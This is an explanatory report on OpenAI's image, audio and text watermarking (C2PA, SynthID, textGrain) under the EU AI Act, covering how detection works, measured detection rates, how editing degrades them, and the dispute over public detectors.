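OpenAI needed a signal that would survive the loss of metadata. In April 2026, its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* announced an invisible watermark for the new image model, but only OpenAI's internal tools could read it. On 19 May, the company announced three changes that made its marks more useful to outsiders.

OpenAI obtained certification under C2PA's conformance programme, which gives other companies a reason to trust and preserve its provenance records. It also added SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to images from ChatGPT, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. SynthID changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, but a detector can find the changes. OpenAI also opened a web page, openai.com/verify, where anyone can upload an image to check for either the records or the watermark.

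The metadata supplies detail and the watermark supplies durability. For an image from ChatGPT, the two typically fare as follows.

| What has happened to the image | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing since download | Present | Present |
| A platform removed the metadata | Lost | Often survives |
| Someone took a screenshot | Lost | May survive |
| Someone cropped or compressed it heavily | Often lost | May be undetectable |

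If only the watermark survives, the person checking cannot tell a genuine news photograph brightened with ChatGPT from an entirely invented scene, because both may carry the same kind of watermark. An intact C2PA record could show the difference. On a help page, OpenAI therefore describes a positive result as evidence that one of its tools "likely processed" the content, and warns that the result does not show who made the content, how much of it AI generated, or whether it is accurate.

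A "no signal" result means only that the page found no OpenAI mark. OpenAI's tools may still have generated the image before the company introduced watermarks, or through a product that isn't covered. Later changes to the image may also have destroyed both its metadata and its SynthID watermark. Images made before watermarking include roughly two years of output from DALL·E 3 and later models, which had metadata but no SynthID. If a platform has removed the metadata from one of these images, the page will find no mark.

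Coverage of newer files also has gaps. OpenAI left out API models that it planned to retire soon, including the image models gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. It set their shutdowns for 23 October and 1 December 2026, so this gap now matters mainly for images that already exist. Coverage of OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service also varies.

Neither the May announcement nor the help page gives a detection rate or false positive rate for SynthID in images, though OpenAI had published both for its 2024 classifier. Without SynthID's rates, a newsroom can treat a positive result as strong evidence but can't calculate how strong it is or estimate how many marked images go undetected.

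### Audio

By May 2024 OpenAI had built an inaudible watermark into Voice Engine, a model for creating custom voices, then available only in a limited research preview. On 31 July 2026 it extended SynthID to audio from ChatGPT and the API, and the verification page began to accept audio files. Verification generally works best on clips of 10 to 60 seconds, and very short or heavily altered clips may show no signal.

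The same update let developers run the checks automatically through an API, which is free up to a usage limit. Newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators can apply for a higher limit, but OpenAI does not offer one for commercial fraud prevention. The page and the API now also accept PDFs with C2PA metadata exported from supported OpenAI tools.

### What outside checkers found

When the verification page opened, Indicator welcomed it as a help to investigators and the public, but noted that synthetic images and video had already flooded the internet. Websites claiming to remove SynthID also existed by then.

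The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reviewed several companies' detectors that summer. EBU (2026) noted that OpenAI's page could not check video and would miss content made before OpenAI added the watermark. Some journalists were uploading screenshots from videos instead. This is unlikely to identify Sora clips, since a screenshot loses the C2PA record and OpenAI added SynthID to images only after the Sora app had closed. The EBU's team had also seen Google's detector miss the watermark in a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. OpenAI's images use the same watermarking technology, though this was not a test of them.

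In August, after California and the EU began requiring detection tools, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS reported a broader test in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. They examined 13 companies, including OpenAI, and ran 243 tests. They found no dedicated public detector for seven of the companies. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator, although this should be the easiest case because each company controls both the mark and the detector.

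In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini whether a photo the White House had posted of an activist contained a SynthID watermark. Gemini answered that Google's AI had altered the photo, and The Intercept published a story saying so. Later attempts with the same image gave different answers. The chatbot may have been at fault rather than the watermark, which is a good reason to use a dedicated detector and to repeat a test that gives a surprising result.

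OpenAI's choice of SynthID became more useful to fact-checkers in October 2026. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October, after launching it for selected testers in 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the detector can identify images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

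People can now check a suspicious picture for several companies' watermarks in one place. A SynthID mark can come from an AI edit of a real photo, so Simons goes too far in writing that the mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. A check that finds no watermark doesn't rule out Meta's image generator, for example, which has its own watermark.

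## Text watermarking under EU law, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, the education software company Rumi found unusual space characters in text from two new ChatGPT models and took them for a hidden watermark. OpenAI replied that they were a quirk of the models' reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced a text watermark on 5 October 2026, two months after the EU began to require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

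### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. Adobe Experience League's *The AI Watermark Paradox* points out that the Act does not prescribe a technique. The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

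Systems that reach the market after 2 August 2026 must comply immediately. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). A company that builds a product on another firm's model can rely on that firm's marks but remains responsible for compliance.

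In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on how companies can meet the duty. It makes an imperceptible watermark a basic requirement, according to *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The Code's rationale is that free text can't carry metadata the way an image file can, so watermarking is almost the only workable method. That makes signed metadata for text much less promising than OpenAI considered it in 2024.

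Around 190 organisations had signed when Anthropic published *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the rules, which exempt very short text. Within the EU, their agreement largely removes the risk of a company losing users to a rival without a watermark.

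### Two ways to comply

OpenAI endorsed the Code on 11 June and also asked that it remain "flexible enough to reflect the limitations of current techniques." At the end of July, OpenAI confirmed in *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* that it was working on provenance measures for text. Information Age noted in August, however, that the company had not explained how or when it would introduce them.

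Anthropic acted first, announcing on 14 August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark, and that it would add the watermark to older models over the following months. It chose to mark text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Codex would mark text for eligible users on all plans in the EU "over the coming weeks." API customers in any country could turn the watermark on for select models, but it would be off by default. OpenAI ruled out a worldwide default at launch, saying that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback." The limit also protects OpenAI from the commercial risk that had worried its leadership, because rivals may still offer unmarked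 text outside the EU.

Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, and OpenAI decides on each application separately. The company published a technical report on the method, which it calls textGrain, and promised an open-source release.

Parts of the plan were in place by late November. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page, explained how API customers could activate the watermark for one project or a whole organisation, and linked to an application form for the detector. It gave no information on the rollout in ChatGPT. On 6 November the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) still described OpenAI's position as "EU-first, rolling out". Sander and colleagues at Meta write that OpenAI "deploys textGrain", but give no details. It is therefore unclear how much of ChatGPT's text in the EU was watermarked when the deadline for older systems passed on 2 December.

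### How textGrain works

Xiang Li, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, is the technical report's first author. Li and Weijie Su, the corresponding author, spent years working out how best to detect Scott Aaronson's Gumbel-max watermark before Su joined OpenAI in May 2026.

In the Gumbel-max scheme, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next token, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. textGrain leaves part of the choice to chance. Li explained the difference with an example in an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is describing the weather and gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% chance each. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance, but someone who holds the key can work out which word was made more likely.

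| Scheme | Chance of "warm" with half the keys | Chance of "warm" with the other half | Entropy left once the key is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| textGrain, in Li's example | 70% | 30% | 88% |
| Gumbel-max | 100% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI controls the values in the last column with an "entropy budget", β, which is the share of the randomness in the model's choices that the key may use up on average. Li's example uses about 12%.

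A small budget keeps answers varied but makes the watermark harder to detect. Suppose a detector only counts how often a text contains the favoured word. With Gumbel-max, 20 out of 20 choices between two equally likely words would match the key, which would happen in about one in a million unmarked texts. With Li's 70/30 split, about 14 of the 20 would match, and 6% of unmarked texts would have at least as many matches. The textGrain detector would need a longer text, such as one with 200 choices, where it would find about 140 matches. Unmarked text almost never has that many.

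A language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, too many to adjust one by one, so textGrain groups them first. The technical report's example, as 机器之心 retells it, has six possible continuations of the words "The morning was".

1. The key and the preceding words sort the vocabulary into random blocks. Here one block holds "warm" and "calm", with a combined probability of 40%. "Cold" and "sunny" share 35%, and "mild" and "bright" share 25%.
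2. The key also produces a table of pseudorandom scores, with a row for each block and several equally likely columns. For each column, the server calculates new block probabilities that favour the blocks with high scores, as far as the entropy budget allows. Averaged over the columns, every block must keep its original probability.
3. The key selects one column. In the example, that column gives the three blocks probabilities of 4%, 69% and 27%.
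4. The server uses fresh randomness to draw a block, and then a token from that block in the model's original proportions. In the example it draws "cold".

With this key, the chance of "cold" rises from 25% to 49%, and the chance of "warm" falls from 30% to 3%. Another key would shift the probabilities differently.

The second step is a problem in optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving quantities from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, write it out in full. The server chooses a joint probability π(*b*, *j*) for every block *b* and column *j* to make

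Σ π(*b*, *j*) *G*(*b*, *j*)

as large as possible, where *G* is the keyed score. Each block's probabilities must add up to its original total, and each of the *m* columns must add up to 1/*m*. The budget adds the condition

*D* ≤ β*H*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's choice and *D* measures how strongly the block depends on the column. *D* is also exactly the entropy that the choice loses, on average, once the key is fixed. This lets OpenAI set the cost of the watermark directly. The budget holds only on average, so an individual choice can lose more or less.

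To test a text, the detector rebuilds the blocks, scores and column for each position from the key and the preceding words. It looks up the score of the block that contains the actual token, converts that score to a number *Y* between 0 and 1, and adds up −ln(1 − *Y*) over the text, as the Gumbel-max detector does with *r*.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI set a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Rijo quotes OpenAI's warning that strong performance under ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

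Editing makes watermarked text much harder to detect. When OpenAI replaced 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66%. When it replaced 25%, the rate fell to 17%.

The fall is so steep because, as with Gumbel-max, changing a token also disrupts the scores of the tokens just after it. If each score depended on five consecutive tokens, randomly changing 10% of the tokens would leave about 59% of the scores intact, and changing 25% would leave about 24%.

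The table below applies these rates to the school with 1,000 essays, 200 of them from ChatGPT. It assumes that every ChatGPT essay carried the watermark and was about 400 tokens long.

| Words replaced | Correct flags | False flags | ChatGPT essays missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 8 | 16 | 96% |
| 10% | 132 | 8 | 68 | 94% |
| 25% | 34 | 8 | 166 | 81% |

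Even after the heavier edit, most of the watermark detector's flags are correct, unlike those of OpenAI's 2023 classifier. But at the rates Jabarian and Imas measured in 2025, GPTZero would do slightly better on unedited text, and it doesn't need a watermark key. The watermark's advantage is that its false positive rate does not depend on a student's writing style.

A real set of essays would also include AI text without OpenAI's watermark, either from other companies' models or from ChatGPT outside the EU. If only 100 of the 200 AI essays had the watermark, the detector would find about 92 of them and miss nearly all the others. Each company has its own key, so a school would need access to several companies' detectors to cover the main chatbots.

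### What a detected mark means

As with images, a positive result shows only that an OpenAI model was probably involved. Li told 樊 that token-level watermarks cannot distinguish AI-written text from human-written text that AI has polished.

How much this matters for a student depends on the kind of help Claude gave. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its detector may flag text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. The risk is small if Claude corrected only grammar and punctuation. Anthropic explains that nearly all the words are then still the student's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word.

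An essay that a student drafts in Polish and translates with ChatGPT would therefore get the same detector result as one written entirely by ChatGPT. To tell the two apart, a school that allows translation would have to ask for the draft or talk to the student.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* raises a different objection, that the watermark will sometimes lead the model to choose a less precise word. This can happen with a particular key, as the fall of "warm" from 30% to 3% illustrates. But a model without a watermark also picks its less likely words at random, and a key is as likely to favour the better word as the worse one. OpenAI ran several benchmarks on its Astra model with the watermark on and found no meaningful loss of performance. Anthropic found no effect on Claude's content, creativity or readability in its own tests. Neither result rules out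 a rare bad choice where exact wording matters, such as in a contract.

### How textGrain compares with other watermarks

OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it had tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. The best available figures come from Sander and colleagues, who tested their own implementation of textGrain on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They adjusted each method so that its answers were equally varied, and used a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is stricter than OpenAI's.

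| Watermark | 200-token answers detected | With speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal2 (Meta) | 91% | 89% |

Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces those it rejects. In the standard set-up, the replacements can lose the watermark. textGrain's own procedure raised its detection rate to 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round of checking. textGrain also adds computation for every token, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds in Meta's main implementation.

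Meta has an interest in promoting its rival scheme, whose two-point lead over textGrain on ordinary generation is within the margin of error. The results support OpenAI's claim about SynthID-Text. They also suggest that speculative decoding is a weakness of textGrain, although OpenAI has not said whether it uses the two together. Meta's 89% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 80% at the same length, because the models and texts differed and Meta used a stricter standard.

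Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December, reports another comparison, in which the company's own watermark detected 91% to 95% of 256-token outputs at a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than textGrain, SynthID-Text or TextSeal2. Three companies have now each found their own method to be at least as good as competing methods. An independent test of all the methods on the same texts, with the same amount of editing, would be more informative.

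Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, also at the University of Pennsylvania, built a mathematical model of heavily edited text in which editing a text of *n* tokens leaves the watermark in a share of positions that shrinks like *n*^(−*p*). The text can also be predictable, with the chance of any token other than the most likely one shrinking like *n*^(−*q*). They proved that, as texts get longer, a detector can reliably find textGrain only if *p* + *q* < 1/2, while Gumbel-max requires only 2*p* + *q* < 1.

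In a 10,000-token text where the most likely token has about a 90% chance at each step, *q* is 1/4. Ignoring constant factors, textGrain would remain detectable if the watermark survived in more than about 10% of positions, and Gumbel-max if it survived in more than about 3%. When the text is not predictable (*q* = 0), both methods have the same limit.

The proof concerns very long texts, so it can't give a detection rate for a student essay. It also doesn't show that preserving variety must weaken a watermark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to textGrain's fixed number of columns, and they construct another scheme that preserves as much entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not. They also propose a better detector that uses the same token scores, so OpenAI could adopt it without changing how it marks text.

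### The dispute over a public detector

Stellman (2026) argues in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that a machine-readable mark is of little use to readers who can't check for it. By November, Claude marked much of its text, but most people could not test for the mark. Anthropic had promised a detection API in August. Teachers and ordinary readers can't use OpenAI's text detector either, although anyone can use the company's verification page for images and audio.

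OpenAI's stated reason is "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The concern is understandable after the 2023 classifier. A false positive on an essay can put a student through a misconduct hearing, whereas one on an image usually misleads a viewer. OpenAI could reduce the risk by setting a stricter threshold and refusing to test short texts.

Li gave 樊 the same reason as Aaronson, that attackers could use an open detector to test their edits. This is a good argument against unlimited access but a weaker one against any public access, because replacing a quarter of the words was enough to defeat the detector most of the time in OpenAI's own tests. Li expects textGrain mainly to catch people who copy and paste AI text unchanged, and they are unlikely to test it first.

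Privacy is less of an obstacle. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark and does not identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations.

There are options between a closed detector and an open one. Li would accept wider access if OpenAI limited who could use the detector and how often, and set rules for interpreting the results. 樊 advises schools and newsrooms to treat a positive result only as a reason for a person to look further, and to be wary of results on short or mathematical texts. Meta's TextSeal2 can use a public key and a secret key. Anyone could run a weaker test with the public key, while Meta would keep the secret key for a full test that could also expose attempts to manipulate the public signal.
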